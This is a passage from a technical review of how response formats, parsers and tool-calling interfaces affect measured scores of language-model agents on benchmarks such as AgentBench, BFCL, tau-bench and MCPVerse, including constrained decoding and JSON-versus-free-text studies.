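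Five of the eight environments reported no invalid formats, which is hard to believe when some of the 27 models scored close to nothing everywhere. Those environments probably gave the model another turn after a malformed reply or counted the reply under a different class. In ALFWorld, 64% of runs ended with an invalid action and none with an invalid format, yet Bhambri and colleagues, using the same game, found models whose commands the parser could not read at all. Whoever writes the harness decides which errors count as invalid formats and which as invalid actions.

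These rates, and to some extent the scores, are specific to the models of 2023. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the database tasks with structured tool calls instead of AgentBench's text layout. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and Llama 2 70B's from 13.0% to 55.5%. After reading execution traces, they attributed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain to fewer parsing failures. That is plausible given the 53% in the table, but they also replaced the rest of the harness. Llama 2 averaged 7.9 steps per task, compared with the five that Liu and colleagues had estimated a task would need, so extra room to recover from errors may explain part of its improvement.

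Later benchmarks kept similar classes of failure. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a wrong final answer, a failure to submit any answer, a format violation and an overflowing context. On its database tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 19% of the time with no examples and 73% with four of its own recent successes in the prompt (16% and 63% in another set of runs). Qwen2.5 7B already succeeded 74% of the time without examples and hardly improved with them. The examples may have taught Llama to write better queries, or just shown it the layout the parser expected. Only the rate of format violations with and without examples could distinguish these explanations, because the success rates fit both.

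### Separate scores for format

Other benchmarks give format a score of its own. *ToolEyes* (2024) divides the number of rounds in the required format by the number of rounds in which the model invokes a tool:

s_FA = N_valid / N

With this choice of N, a model that should have called a tool but wrote only prose may not add to N, so the failure would not change the format score. Call frequency is needed to detect such failures.

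T-Eval, a benchmark from 2023, splits tool use into six subtasks: plan, reason, retrieve, understand, instruct and review. According to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025), it has 23,305 test cases. Its subtasks come in a string version and a JSON version, so an evaluator can see how a model copes when the demand on format changes. *ToLeaP* (2025) has results for both. Three of its models, with scores out of 100:

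| Model | Instruct: string | Instruct: JSON | Retrieve: string | Retrieve: JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68.7 | 0.3 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 54.9 | 94.6 | 88.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 66.6 | 98.7 | 93.6 | 62.5 |

Llama 2 scored 69 on the string version of "instruct" but near zero on the JSON version, so the low JSON score must be largely a matter of format. JSON does not always lower scores, however. The newer Qwen models did much better with JSON on one subtask and worse on another. The gap between the string and JSON scores is not a pure measure of formatting, because the two versions may differ in grading strictness and a required format may affect the reasoning itself.

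The fourth version of BFCL tests format sensitivity in its own right, along with web search and memory, according to *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for the benchmark-running program EvalScope. The page lists 22 subsets with 5,106 samples in total, but none is named for format sensitivity, so BFCL results from EvalScope may not include a separate format score.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, proposes dividing tool use further into choosing the right tool, giving correct arguments, executing the call without an error, and recovering from a failure. Its recovery rate measures how often an agent finishes a task despite at least one failed tool call. This is close to P(success | rejected) in the identity, but it also covers calls that parsed correctly and failed when they ran.

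### Transient and fatal errors

The damage from a malformed call depends on what the model does next. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Replan for Error Recovery*, using a simulator where vision-language models control a robot arm. The model sees an image and calls one tool, with four possible actions: pick, place, home (move the arm out of the way) and done. All models had the same system prompt and tool definitions, and each ran 1,503 episodes. Wang and colleagues counted missing calls, calls that the parser could not read, and readable calls with an invalid tool or arguments, then checked whether the model ever returned to a valid call.

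| Model | Malformed turns | Episodes affected | Episodes with no valid call afterwards | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 824 | 499 | 10 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.2% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 608 | 77 | 38 | 12.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4,459 | 1,304 | 60 | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4,257 | 1,351 | 0 | 8.1% |

Following the response format and solving the task are separate abilities. The model that solved the most tasks made format errors in a third of its episodes, while a model with perfect formatting solved only 18% of the tasks.

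The models also made different kinds of errors. Qwen3.8-Max omitted the tool call in 744 of its malformed turns, whereas RoboBrain never omitted a call but gave an invalid tool or arguments 503 times. RoboBrain's 608 malformed turns were also heavily clustered, occurring in only 77 episodes. If they had been spread at random across episodes of equal length, they would have affected about 500.

Wang and colleagues conclude that most format errors are transient. No model was left without a valid call in more than 4.0% of episodes, so they think format barely distorts the comparison between models. This seems right for the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol's five errors all count as fatal, but each was the only malformed turn in its episode, so it must have been the last turn. Five episodes out of 1,503 also make little difference to the comparison.

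The conclusion is too generous for the weaker models. The simulator allows 2N + 4 turns for N targets. Each target takes a pick and a place, and the final "done" takes one more turn, which leaves about three to spare. InternVL3.5-8B averaged 3.4 malformed turns per affected episode and Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 3.2, so a typical affected episode had no spare turns left, even if the model's later calls were all perfect. A valid call afterwards is also weak evidence that the model recovered. Qwen3-VL-2B made one in all 1,351 of its affected episodes, but went on to execute an action that changed the state of the scene in only 404. These models might well have failed anyway. We can't tell from the counts, but we also can't conclude from them that the format errors were harmless.

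In *The Tool Decathlon*, a benchmark of 108 long tasks with 604 tools, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated calls to nonexistent tools from errors that occurred while running real tools. Across models, they found no significant correlation between how often these running errors occurred and the success rate. They suggest that models can learn how a tool works from its error messages. Calls to nonexistent tools seemed more harmful, and leading models made few of them.

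Yet within most models, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without any. Both findings can be true because a good model may run into more errors by exploring more, while any given model hits most of its errors on hard tasks. Since hard tasks are more likely to fail anyway, the lower success rate of runs with errors doesn't measure how much the errors themselves reduce success.

Format failures can be very rare with current models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran 16 model configurations on 555 business tasks each, for a total of 8,880 attempts. Only two attempts ended in a tool-call error, both because the model invented a call. Each configuration failed between 91 and 198 tasks overall, and the most common problem was choosing the wrong action. With so few tool-call errors, improving format compliance could barely raise these scores.

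### One reply under three rules

All of these counts depend on what the parser accepts. Suppose the model in the lamp task has chosen the right lamp and only has the exchange call left to make. It writes "I'll submit the exchange now:" and then a valid JSON call.

| Rule | Verdict | Format compliance on this step | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply must be JSON; no retry | Rejected | 0 of 1 | Failed |
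| The whole reply must be JSON; error message and one retry, which the model gets right | Rejected, then accepted | 1 of 2 | Solved, one turn later |
| Take everything from the first brace to the last | Accepted | 1 of 1 | Solved |

The model chooses the same lamp in every row, but an evaluator could report format compliance of 0%, 50% or 100%, and either success or failure on the task.

Differences this large also occur in practice. Shahriar and Mastoi's parser removed code fences (the marks that set off a block of code) and took the text from the first brace to the last. With this parser, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 79% with random sampling, the best result in the study. Of 1,000 replies from all the models, however, only five were valid JSON exactly as the model had written them.

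Shahriar and Mastoi sensibly argue that the recovery step should count as part of the agent and that evaluators should measure it separately. Even the tolerant parser could not read most replies. About nine in ten failures happened at parsing. Their table of results by stage implies 688 of 732, while their text gives 588 of 658.

A strict format rule can remove a model from a study. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) placed groups of agents in simulated worlds. In its second phase, the parser required the whole reply to be JSON and invalidated an agent at its second failed parse. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose before the JSON, and it lost 138 agents and all 50 of its worlds as a result. A parser that read from the first brace to the last would have accepted 308 of its 309 invalid replies. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake, but only in agents whose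 failure didn't affect the others, so it kept its worlds. A results table would have left out only Haiku, even though both models made the same mistake.

A parser can be too tolerant of format errors. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a small model inside a mobile word game, where the parser ended up with three layers of recovery. The first stripped code fences, and the second searched for a JSON object inside prose. The third did some of the model's work by handling keys in the wrong language, such as "palabra" for "word", and guessing each field from the type of its value.

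A parser can also misread the model's output. In *Agentic Skill Optimization over Lie Algebroids* (2026), a fallback parser searched prose for connections the model had marked as closed, and could pick up ones listed as "not closed". Something similar can happen with tool calls. If a model drafts a call and then writes a corrected one, a parser that takes the first complete JSON object runs the draft. A parser that takes everything from the first brace to the last gets both objects with prose between them, and rejects both.

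### Rescoring saved replies

When each task has only one reply, an evaluator can measure the effect of a parser by running a second parser over the saved replies. *FAER* shows why this is better than changing the prompt and the parser together. With the replies held fixed, the new parser raised accuracy from 73.4% to 82.8%. Adding an explicit formatting instruction to the prompt changed the model's final answer on a quarter of the problems and shortened its replies from 269 tokens to 207 on average. The instruction appeared to raise accuracy by 3.1 points under the old parser and to lower it by 6.3 points under the new one. With 64 problems, neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but an evaluator with only the old parser might have concluded that the instruction helped and kept it.

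This method does not work for multi-turn tasks. If the harness rejected a call on turn 3, the saved transcript has no result for that call, and the model wrote everything from turn 4 onward in response to an error message. Accepting the call afterwards cannot recover the conversation that would have followed. For this reason, *Beyond Successful Play* treats corrected conditions as separate live runs.

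*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) takes the same view, and calls a run that stops at the parser censored, because what the model would have done next is unknown. The paper reports two reruns of one set of 200 BFCL cases with a repaired interface. The parser could now read the model's first reply in 197 cases in one run and 196 in the other. The model succeeded in 19 cases both times, so the broken interface had not been hiding a high success rate.

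### Formats that the task does not state

In some benchmarks, unlike the cases discussed so far, the model has to guess what format to use. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that search agents' transcripts for benchmark flaws, including ambiguous answer formats. People then checked a sample of the results.

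The clearest cases came from CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its grader requires an exact match, but many tasks do not specify how many significant digits to give. If the expected answer for a line's color is "blue", the grader marks "light blue" or a matching color code as wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, some reasonable fixes failed hidden tests because they did not use a directory name that the task never mentioned. In KernelBench, in which agents write fast GPU code, the system prompt and the user prompt seemed to specify different kinds of output, which the human graders considered only a potential problem.

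The scanners are better at finding possible problems in a benchmark than at ruling them out. For ambiguous formats, the scanner built on GPT-5.4 flagged an estimated 25% of the transcripts that human reviewers judged to have a clear problem, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 45%. At least one scanner flagged an estimated 61%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 89%. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, which may have inflated the agreement.

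In a case like "light blue", a low score says little about the model's ability to follow a format, because there was no stated format to follow. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) offers a useful way to put this. If E(τ) is the evaluator's verdict on a run τ and H(τ) is an expert's judgment of whether the task succeeded, the evaluator is in error whenever

E(τ) ≠ H(τ)

By this definition, rejecting "light blue" is probably an evaluator error. Rejecting a call because a sentence precedes it is harder to classify. An expert who cares only about the lamp would call the run a success, but one who has to connect the model to a strict program would not.

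"Format" can also cover much more than tool calls. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, found invalid format in 75.0% of failed runs, but its category is broader than the one behind AgentBench's database problem. It includes wrong filenames, missing fields and reports without the required metadata. A user who asked for a file under a particular name would regard a wrong name as a failure of the task. Runs could also have several faults at once, and 95.4% of the failed ones had missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to real tools. The 75% therefore cannot be used as an estimate of P(rejected), and fixing every format fault would have turned few of those failures into successes.

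## Text templates compared with native function calling

When Zhu and colleagues reran AgentBench's database tasks with structured tool calls, they also replaced the rest of the harness, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. A fairer comparison runs one model on the same tasks with the same grader and changes only how the model receives its tools and writes its calls. Several researchers have made such comparisons and disagree about which interface is better.

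### What changes with the interface

| | Text template | Native function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Who inserts the tool descriptions | The harness, in the system prompt | The server, using the model's chat template |
| What marks a call | Ordinary text, such as "Action:" | A pattern specific to the model family, often with reserved tokens |
| Where the model learned the layout | Mostly from the prompt | Mostly from training |
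| Who supplies the parser | The evaluator | The model's provider, or the serving software |

BFCL, Patil and colleagues' leaderboard, can run a model with native function calling or with a text template. An unofficial *bfcl guide* calls these FC (function calling) mode and Prompt mode. A difference between a model's scores in the two modes could come from any row of the table. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares JSON calls with Python scripts on BFCL. It holds the task, the functions and the grading fixed, but even this careful design changes the prompt and the parser together.

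With a text template, the evaluator has to anticipate how each model formats its replies. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger found that two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, began their replies with a block of reasoning that the strict parser rejected. Llama 4 Scout wrapped its replies in code fences. Either behavior would have caused whole series of runs to score zero if the researchers had not changed the parser. With native function calling, the server's parser normally handles these differences, but serving the model with the wrong parser causes the same problem.

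Native calling has its own restrictions, some of which can alter the task. According to *Tool Formats*, the documentation for gptme, an open-source agent that supports both kinds of interface, OpenAI limits tool descriptions to 1,024 characters, so gptme truncates longer ones. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) encountered a 64-character limit on GPT-4o's tool names in *Live API-Bench*, and Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) encountered a limit of 128 tools in *MCPVerse*. However, many providers apply constrained decoding to native calls, which nearly eliminates malformed ones.

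### Evidence for native calling

The best-known comparison is in τ-bench (2024), where Yao and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on the retail tasks in three ways: native function calling, a text version of ReAct, and an Act-only version without the Thought line. The text prompts contained no solved examples and asked for each action as JSON. For the strongest models, function calling beat ReAct, and ReAct beat the Act-only version.

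These scores appear only in a bar chart, but a printed error count indicates the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.1 calls per retail task with a nonexistent customer, product, order or item number when it used function calling, and 6.3 when it used the Act format. Neither version required the model to reason first, so this comparison is fairly direct. Yao and colleagues suspect that the Thought line helps text agents handle an unfamiliar action format. Giving the function-calling agents a "think" tool did not improve their scores.

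The test may slightly favor function calling, because Yao and colleagues checked the simulated customers' instructions using GPT-4 Turbo with function calling. They could have missed an instruction that confused only a text agent.

Their main results also mix the two interfaces. Every model used function calling except Llama 3 70B, which didn't support it natively and used text ReAct instead. Llama came last with an average of 14.6%, just behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 15.4% and Claude 3 Haiku at 16.7%. If the text format lowered Llama's average by even one percentage point, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have ranked last without that effect.

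MCPVerse has a much larger effect, on newer models. It contains 250 tasks and more than 550 real tools, and its "Oracle" setting gives the model only the tools that a task needs, while "Standard" gives it more than 220. Lei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 both natively and with prompt-based calling:

| Setting | Native | Prompt-based | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 62.3% | 35.6% | −26.7 |
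| Standard | 62.4% | 15.1% | −47.3 |

Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between their prompt's template and the one the model was trained on. That may explain much of the loss, but a mismatch in how the model writes calls should cause about the same loss in both settings. The loss is far larger with 220 tools, so the model probably also had trouble finding the right tool in a long list pasted into the prompt.

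The paper's main table combines this effect with a change of setting. GPT-5 scored 68.1% in Oracle with native calling and 23.4% in Standard with prompt-based calling. This drop doesn't show that GPT-5 cannot cope with many tools, because the calling method changed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with native calling in both settings, lost only about three points. GPT-4o's prompt-based results deserve no weight until someone checks them, because its overall score in Standard and its scores on the three difficulty levels are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the largest setting, which is almost certainly a copying error.

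Native calling also helped some smaller open-weight models. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Mistral Small 24B answered 46% of table problems correctly with a plain-text loop and 63% with the native interface. Llama 3.1 8B used up its whole call budget in 61% of table episodes with the text loop, but in only 8% with native calling. On mathematics, that share fell from 71% to 20%. In most domains, the native interface also made model comparisons less sensitive to prompt wording.

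### Comparisons with mixed results

Elder and colleagues built Live API-Bench by turning questions about databases into chains of tool calls. Their SLOT collection has seven general tools, such as "filter" and "sort", with many possible arguments. The SEL collection replaces most of these arguments with extra tools, so the model chooses from about 49 tools per question. Questions in each collection need nearly three calls on average, and the model has to write the whole chain without seeing any results.

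Researchers tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both with the tools described in the prompt and with the tools declared through native function calling. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's calls that are right) with recall (the share of the required calls that it makes).

| Collection and interface | Choice of tool (F1) | Arguments (F1) | Questions completed |
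|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT, prompt | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3% |
| SLOT, native | 0.66 | 0.42 | 3% |
| SEL, prompt | 0.40 | 0.46 | 9% |
| SEL, native | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0% |

On SLOT, GPT-4o seems to choose tools much better with the native interface than in prompt mode. Its argument score is much lower with the native interface, but it is doubtful that the model fills in arguments worse, because the grader scores them only where the model chose the right tool. In prompt mode the model made only 15% of the required calls, so its argument score of 0.71 covers a small and probably easy selection. Conditional success rates have the same bias. GPT-4o got no more than about 20 of the 665 questions completely right with either interface.

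The SEL result is harder to explain. GPT-4o completed around 60 questions in prompt mode and essentially none with native calling, even though its argument score was higher with native calling. The 64-character limit on tool names may explain this. SLOT's seven tools have short names, but SEL has a separate retrieval tool for every database column, and some of those names may have been too long to declare. If so, the low completion count reflects a restriction of the interface rather than a weakness of the model.

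For the third collection, REST, where each question needs one call to a specialized tool, Elder and colleagues report results only for prompt mode, with a completion rate of 38%. GPT-4o's headline completion rates of 38%, 9% and 3% therefore all come from prompt mode. Letting the model see each result before its next call raised them to 50%, 12% and 15%. The fivefold increase, from 3% to 15%, was on SLOT, where the choice of interface made no difference to completion.

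Results on BFCL are also mixed. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tests models in both Prompt mode and native function-calling mode where they support both. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B were more accurate in Prompt mode in every category, even though they had been trained on the native format. GPT-5 nano did clearly better in Prompt mode on simple tasks but much better in native mode on multi-turn tasks.

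GPT-5 nano did poorly on simple tasks because it could do the mathematics itself. In the example of the die, a model that works out 0.0013 without calling the binomial function has answered the user correctly, but BFCL counts a missing call as a failure. Prompt mode probably helped because its instructions require a call. The two modes would then differ mostly in how often the model calls a function. Native calling isn't always the cause of direct answers, however, since GPT-4o also tended to answer questions itself on REST, with the tools in the prompt.

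The EngGPT2 comparison reports each model's better mode. This seems generous to everyone, but it favors models that have two modes to choose from. If both modes have the same true score μ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the better result is

E[max(X₁, X₂)] = μ + σ/√π ≈ μ + 0.56σ

With a standard deviation of two points, a model with two modes gains about 1.1 points from luck alone over a model that supports only Prompt mode.

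### The case for plain language

Johnson, Pain and West (2025) argue in *Natural Language Tools* that it might be better to let a model choose tools in plain words and leave the code to the harness. Their reason is that language models are trained on far more ordinary prose than function calls, and a developer's special training may only partly make up for this. They also cite earlier work in which requiring JSON lowered mathematics scores.

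In their design, a "selector" model reads the user's message, writes down its thoughts, and then lists every available tool with YES or NO next to it. For a music venue's customer-service agent with three tools, the output might be:

```
Thinking: She is asking about a ticket she bought in May.
Website information – NO
Past Purchases – YES
Talk to a Human – NO
Assessment finished.
```

A simple parser runs the tools marked YES, and another model can then use the results to write the reply. Johnson and colleagues compared this selector with native function calling in two scenarios, the music venue (seven tools) and a mental-health service (eight tools). A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected set of tools. Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with native calling to 87.5% with plain language, and all ten models improved. The table shows the accuracy of six of them,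 in percent.

| Model | Native | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 95 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38 | 72 |

The method also extends tool use to models without native support, such as DeepSeek-R1, which reached 94%. To check whether the gain depended on the specific wording of the prompts, the researchers had GPT-5 nano rewrite all the system prompts and tool descriptions. The rewriting lowered the plain-language score from 89.6% to 85.3% and slightly raised the native one, from 68.4% to 69.9%. Plain language still scored higher, but its lead fell from 21.2 points to 15.4, so some of the original advantage probably came from a well-tuned prompt.

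The effect is large and consistent, but it applies to a narrow kind of task. None of the tools takes an argument, so the test cannot detect errors like the one in the lamp exchange, where GPT-4o chose the right tool but gave it the wrong lamp. Every trial is also a single turn, so no model has to read a result and decide what to do next.

The number of trials gives an exaggerated idea of the evidence. There were 6,400, but only 32 different user messages:

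32 messages × 10 models × 2 interfaces × 2 prompt versions × 5 repeats = 6,400

An average gain of 18.4 points corresponds to about six of those 32 messages, and GPT-5's six-point gain corresponds to about two. Repeating the messages measures how consistently a model handles them, but not how it would handle others.

Johnson and colleagues credit part of the gain to separating tool selection from reply writing, but their experiment does not test this because both versions selected tools in a separate step and neither had to write a reply. The native version's prompt also describes an assistant whose only job is to read a message and call the relevant "checking functions". An ordinary native agent that does both jobs at once might score lower than 69%, but the experiment did not include one.

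The native version had some handicaps of its own. Its system prompt contained all the tool descriptions, and the harness sent them again through the native interface. The plain-language version cut input from 1,070 tokens to 563. Johnson and colleagues attribute this largely to the absence of JSON, but much of the saving must come from sending the descriptions once instead of twice. Both versions also used the same descriptions, even though the one for psychological quizzes includes the advice "May need to say YES" to another tool, and the native version doesn't ask for YES answers.

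The most important difference may be that the selector has to consider every tool and write down a decision, while a native model can make one call and stop. Fourteen of the 32 messages needed more than one tool, and the native version failed more often on these. Johnson and colleagues include this checklist effect among their five possible explanations. They did not test a JSON object with "true" or "false" for each tool, which would keep the checklist but remove the plain language. If that version scored about 87%, the plain-language format would have little to do with the gain.

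Open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average and closed ones 10.6. Johnson and colleagues think this is because closed providers invest more in training for tool use. That is plausible, but they ran all the open-weight models through one host, Together AI, so its chat templates and parsers were part of the native condition. Kimi K2's 40% could be a failure of the model or of the software that read its calls, and data on format compliance would help show which. The experiment is good evidence that models using native calling overlook tools when several are relevant, but much weaker evidence that JSON is the cause.

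### Compact replacements for JSON

A less radical idea is to keep structured calls but drop most of JSON's quotation marks, braces and repeated labels. Kutschka and Geiger tested two such notations, TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) and TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation). TOON writes similar items as rows of a table. TRON declares a repeated structure once and then lists only the values. The parameters of the binomial function look like this in the three notations:

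```
JSON  {"params": [{"name": "n", "type": "integer"},
                  {"name": "k", "type": "integer"},
                  {"name": "p", "type": "float"}]}

TOON  params[3]{name,type}:
        n,integer
        k,integer
        p,float

TRON  class A: name,type
      {"params": [A("n","integer"),A("k","integer"),A("p","float")]}
```

The study tested both on four tool-use benchmarks with five open-weight configurations, one of which was Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off. In one condition, the models read tool descriptions and results in the new notation but still wrote calls in JSON. In the other, they also wrote calls in the new notation. All runs used text prompts, because native interfaces format tool descriptions automatically and return calls only as JSON. The study therefore measures how much models depend on JSON, but not whether native calling outperforms a text template.

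The BFCL results, in percent, cover the three configurations with the clearest contrast between reading and writing:

| Configuration | JSON | Reads TOON | Reads TRON | Reads and writes TOON | Reads and writes TRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 82.9 | 57.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 55.0 |

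Reading an unfamiliar notation sometimes barely lowered a model's accuracy, but writing one always lowered it noticeably. Most of the loss was in tasks that require several calls at once, where accuracy fell to almost zero for most combinations of model and notation. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that models trained to write parallel calls in JSON cannot transfer that structure to other notations.

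The paper's summary of the reading condition is that TRON saves up to 27% of tokens and stays within 14 points of JSON's accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks. Both figures come from the same configuration, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. More than half of that configuration's average saving came from BFCL, where it used 60% fewer tokens with TRON and its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 49.6%. TRON *increased* token use on BFCL for the other four configurations, so the notation alone can't have produced the 60% saving. The model was probably writing less or giving up sooner, and I would not call that compression. The paper's description of TRON as a "drop-in replacement" is also too generous, because accuracy on BFCL fell by at least 26 points in three of the five configurations.

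Some scores also rose. Mistral's accuracy on MCPToolBenchPP, a benchmark of single calls, increased by 13 points when it read TOON instead of JSON, and by 17 when it read TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that removing JSON's punctuation leaves less noise for the model to attend to. But Mistral scored only 8.3% with JSON, which is strangely low for a model that got 89% on BFCL. Something specific to that prompt or parser may have lowered the JSON score.

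In multi-turn tasks, a compact notation can increase token use, because a call that the parser cannot read leads to another round of reasoning, which takes far more tokens than the shorter call saved. When Qwen3-32B with reasoning wrote TOON instead of JSON on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of long tasks with live tools, it used 41% more tokens and its success rate fell from 5.7% to 1.1%.

In pilot runs, Kutschka and Geiger kept the Thought, Action and Action Input labels and asked for TOON or TRON inside the Action Input field. Adoption "collapsed", and the models went back to writing JSON. The researchers then removed the labels and had the model write its whole turn as one TOON or TRON document. They give no adoption rate for either arrangement, so it is unclear how many of the later failures occurred because the model wrote JSON instead. If their account of the pilot is right, the old text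 template itself prompts models to write JSON, and getting a model to change one part of a familiar layout may be harder than getting it to replace the whole layout.

### When native calling helps

Native calling is the better default when a task has many tools or several turns and the model's developer trained it for this interface. The clearest evidence is Claude Sonnet 4's loss of 47 points with a long pasted list, and GPT-5 nano's multi-turn results also support this. This assumes that the server uses the right chat template and parser, which an evaluator who hosts an open-weight model can't take for granted. A plain prompt also sometimes works better even when native support exists, as it did for the two small Llama models.

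Native function calling has the smallest advantage over text templates, or does worse, when the model has to pick every relevant tool from a short list without filling in arguments. A checklist is hard to outscore on that task. Native calling can also lose points for reasons that have little to do with the model's competence, such as a long tool name or a grader that requires an unnecessary call.

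gptme gives somewhat different practical advice. Its documentation recommends plain code blocks for the strongest models in long sessions, because native tool descriptions take up space in every request, and recommends native calling for models that invent arguments. These are rules of thumb, and the same page tells users to prefer measured results for their own model. That seems wise, since the newest flagship model in any of the paired comparisons here is GPT-5, from 2025. Later models have probably had more training on native calls, which should favor that interface, but they may also be better at following an unfamiliar template, which would narrow the gap.

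## Whether a required format weakens reasoning

Johnson and colleagues argued for plain language partly on the grounds that models do worse at mathematics when they have to answer in JSON. Such losses do occur, but they can arise in three ways.

- The instruction to use a format may change how the model works. For example, it may write down less of its reasoning because it is filling in fields.
- The order of the fields may force an answer before the reasoning. A model writes from left to right, so if the "answer" field comes first, nothing in the "reasoning" field can affect it.
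- Constrained decoding may block tokens that the model would have chosen, including the opening words of its reasoning.

An evaluator can quickly fix a bad field order, and can often apply the format constraint only to the part of the reply that needs it, but the effect of the format instruction itself is harder to remove.

### Constrained decoding on a short call

At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that the format's grammar forbids to zero, then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

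p_constrained(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is allowed]

Here x_t is the next token and x_<t is all the text before it. The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the format is a JSON object with a single text field, "city". With invented probabilities, and several tokens merged into each step, generation might go like this:

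| Output so far | What the model favors | What the grammar allows | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `I` 70%, `{` 20% | `{` | `{` |
| `{` | `"city":` 90% | `"city":` | `"city":` |
| `{"city":` | `"San Francisco"` 80% | Any text in quotes | `"San Francisco"` |
| `{"city": "San Francisco"` | `,` 50%, `}` 40% | `}` | `}` |

The constraint helps in the last row, where it stops the model from adding a field that the tool does not have. It may hurt in the first row, where the model had to start the call instead of writing something like "I need the forecast tool for this".

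Rescaling can also change a decision. Suppose a model must write either "get_weather" or "None". It assigns a 30% probability to "get_weather", 10% to "None", and 60% to other sentences, nearly all of which would have ended in no call. Without masking, the model would make no call about 70% of the time. After masking, "get_weather" has a 75% probability and "None" has 25%.

A grammar can avoid both problems by leaving the reasoning unconstrained. *Structural Tag Usage*, from the documentation of the constrained-decoding library XGrammar, describes a format in which the model may write anything until a trigger appears, such as the start of a function tag.

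| Stretch of output | What the grammar allows |
|---|---|
| "She wants the weather in San Francisco, so I need the forecast tool." | Anything |
| An opening tag that names get_weather | After the trigger, only the names of declared tools |
| `{"city": "San Francisco"}` | Only JSON that fits this tool's parameters |
| The closing tag | Only the closing tag |
| Any further text | Anything, until the next trigger |

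A developer can also require a block of reasoning first and cap its length. If the developer requires at least one tool call in this format, the grammar no longer allows free text before the call, so the reasoning needs its own block.

Requiring the whole reply to follow a format can prevent tool use altogether. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that open-weight models stopped calling tools when a JSON schema for the final answer was active. A Qwen model opens a tool call with an angle bracket, but a JSON reply has to open with a brace, so the mask that enforces the schema blocked the call at its first character. One model produced "Simulated Web Search Results" instead. Letting the model finish its tool calls before applying the schema to the final reply fixed the problem. An evaluator who didn't notice the conflict would record a call frequency of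 zero and might blame the model.

### The first measurements and a rebuttal

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how much required formats lower model performance. It used three reasoning tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. It also used four classification tasks, including choosing among 49 diagnoses.

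They compared four levels of restriction: free text, free text that a second step converts into the required format, an instruction to answer in a format such as JSON, and JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON. The two-step method scored almost the same as free text. The table shows some of the other results as percentages, averaged over prompt variations.

| Task and model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
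|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters, Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Diagnosis, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
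| Diagnosis, Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

JSON usually lowered scores on the reasoning tasks and raised them on diagnosis, perhaps because it restricted the models to valid answers. One of the worst results was GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.8% on the last-letter task in JSON mode. The model put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so that score measures how well it does the task without reasoning.

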